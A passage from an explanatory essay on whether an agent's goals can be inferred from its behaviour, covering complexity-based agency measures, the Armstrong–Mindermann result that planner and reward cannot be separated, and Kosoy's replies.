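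But this creates a new limit. Suppose a program of $c$ bits can work out the best policy for any goal we give it. Together with a description of $U$, it makes a program of about $K(U)+c$ bits that achieves $U$ at least as well as any agent can. A random policy is this program with a probability of about $2^{-(K(U)+c)}$, so the denominator can't be smaller than that. The fraction, and therefore the evidence for the agent's goal, can't exceed a fixed factor of about $2^c$, however capable the agent is. Orseau and colleagues found the same limit when they allowed their devices to contain planners.

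The limit comes from treating a short program as simple even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes a related measure of how agent-like a policy is, and expects the measure to eventually need a notion of complexity suited to agents with limited computing power. No version of that notion developed so far would resolve the problem.

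Favouring simpler goals can also select the wrong one. Another reader compared two possible human goals: happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain, and what people would value if they were much wiser, which wouldn't include being kept happy in a vat. An ordinary person's behaviour probably serves both about equally well, but the chemical goal is probably simpler, so the rule ranks it higher.

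### Goals and irrationality

Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, we need to know how good it is at pursuing goals, which we can't judge without knowing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't separate an agent's goal from its skill by observing its behaviour, even if we prefer simple explanations.

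Let a planner $p$ be any procedure that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skills, habits and biases. What we can observe, at best, is the complete policy $\pi = p(R)$, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Many pairs of a planner and a reward function produce the same policy:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ does;
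- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing, with a penalty for doing exactly what $\pi$ does;
- a planner that ignores the reward and follows $\pi$, with any reward function at all.

The last pair shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Testing the agent in more environments can't distinguish between these pairs, because they all predict the same behavior in every environment.

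Choosing the simplest pair would probably not select the true one. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of a description of $\pi$ and a short program that is the same for every policy (if we take the reward in the last pair to be zero). No compatible pair can be much shorter, because running the pair produces $\pi$, so the pair is itself a description of $\pi$. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The true pair is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and which express preferences.

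Simplicity can't even determine the sign of the goal. If we replace $R$ by $-R$ in the true pair $(p, R)$, and the new planner reverses the sign of its input before doing what $p$ would have done, the behaviour is the same and the description is hardly any longer. An eater could want to destroy gliders and be good at it, or want to preserve them and be consistently wrong about how. Someone who tried to help the eater by maximising the wrong reward would do it as much harm as possible.

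### Replies to the result

Kosoy believes that behaviour can reveal goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she replies that a reward for following a particular policy is about as complicated as the policy itself. Her measure subtracts the complexity of the goal from the agent's success at it, so such a goal scores close to zero. If an agent is very good at pursuing $U$, nearly every random policy does better than it at pursuing the reversed goal, $-U$, so the denominator is close to 1 and the behaviour provides no evidence for $-U$ either.

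This works because the rule doesn't include different planners. It relies on the assumption that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, which is reasonable for most agents. But that assumption doesn't come from the behaviour itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some such assumption is unavoidable. They call such assumptions normative, because the assumptions partly determine what we count as the agent's real preferences. Kosoy's reply is useful because it shows that one simple assumption may be enough, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

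She also argues that human irrationality is less of an obstacle than it seems. People often change their behaviour when they learn about a bias, which suggests that the bias was never part of what they wanted. She prefers to explain biases by limited computing power or information, errors that would disappear under ideal conditions, or noise. This seems right about many biases, but a complete policy already includes how someone would react to learning about a bias, and the absurd pairs reproduce that reaction too. The reaction is therefore evidence about what someone wants only if we already assume that people correct their mistakes and keep their preferences.

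Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour would determine its utility function, apart from differences too small to affect its choices. According to a later note in the text, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. If the agent's beliefs are also unknown, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests inferring only the product of probability and utility, because an agent that considers an outcome half as likely but cares twice as much about it makes the same choices.

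The goals of less capable agents are harder to infer. Kosoy doesn't expect a rock to have a well-defined utility function, and she thinks a goal can presumably be inferred exactly only in the limit of perfect agency. This complicates her intended application, an AI that pursues a person's goals better than the person can. A perfect agent wouldn't need this help, and with an imperfect one, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively.

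The forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's telos as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that fits that behaviour. It questions whether there is much reason to describe people by a goal, even if some utility function fits everything we do. Evolution gave us many separate adaptations, such as a liking for sugar, and a list of these may describe our decisions about as briefly as any utility function could.

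### Which methods depend on the assumption

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Oesterheld's formula, because the formula fixes the planner in advance. The hypothetical chooser is approximately rational, so each structure has definite probabilities for its goals once someone has specified the priors and the chooser. However, the formula treats a structure's systematic mistakes as preferences. If a machine made of gliders always turned left because of a fault in its wiring, the most likely chooser would be one who wanted it to turn left. We could try to avoid this by allowing irrational choosers and giving simple ones more weight, but then the theorem would apply.

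The hedonistic version also makes this assumption, and adds a similar one about beliefs. It leaves out errors like Bob's overconfidence. The approach of Orseau and colleagues has much the same limitation, since their agents make only random mistakes. A triangle that reliably fled from the red balloon because it mistook red for green would fit none of their four goals well, and would probably count as a device.

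The causal experiments with the mouse show which variable an agent's decisions respond to, however we divide its behaviour into skill and preference. But a mouse that avoids cheese adapts to the cheese's location just as a hungry one does, so the causal graph would have the same arrows for both mice. We would still have to assume that the mouse is competent before concluding that it likes cheese.
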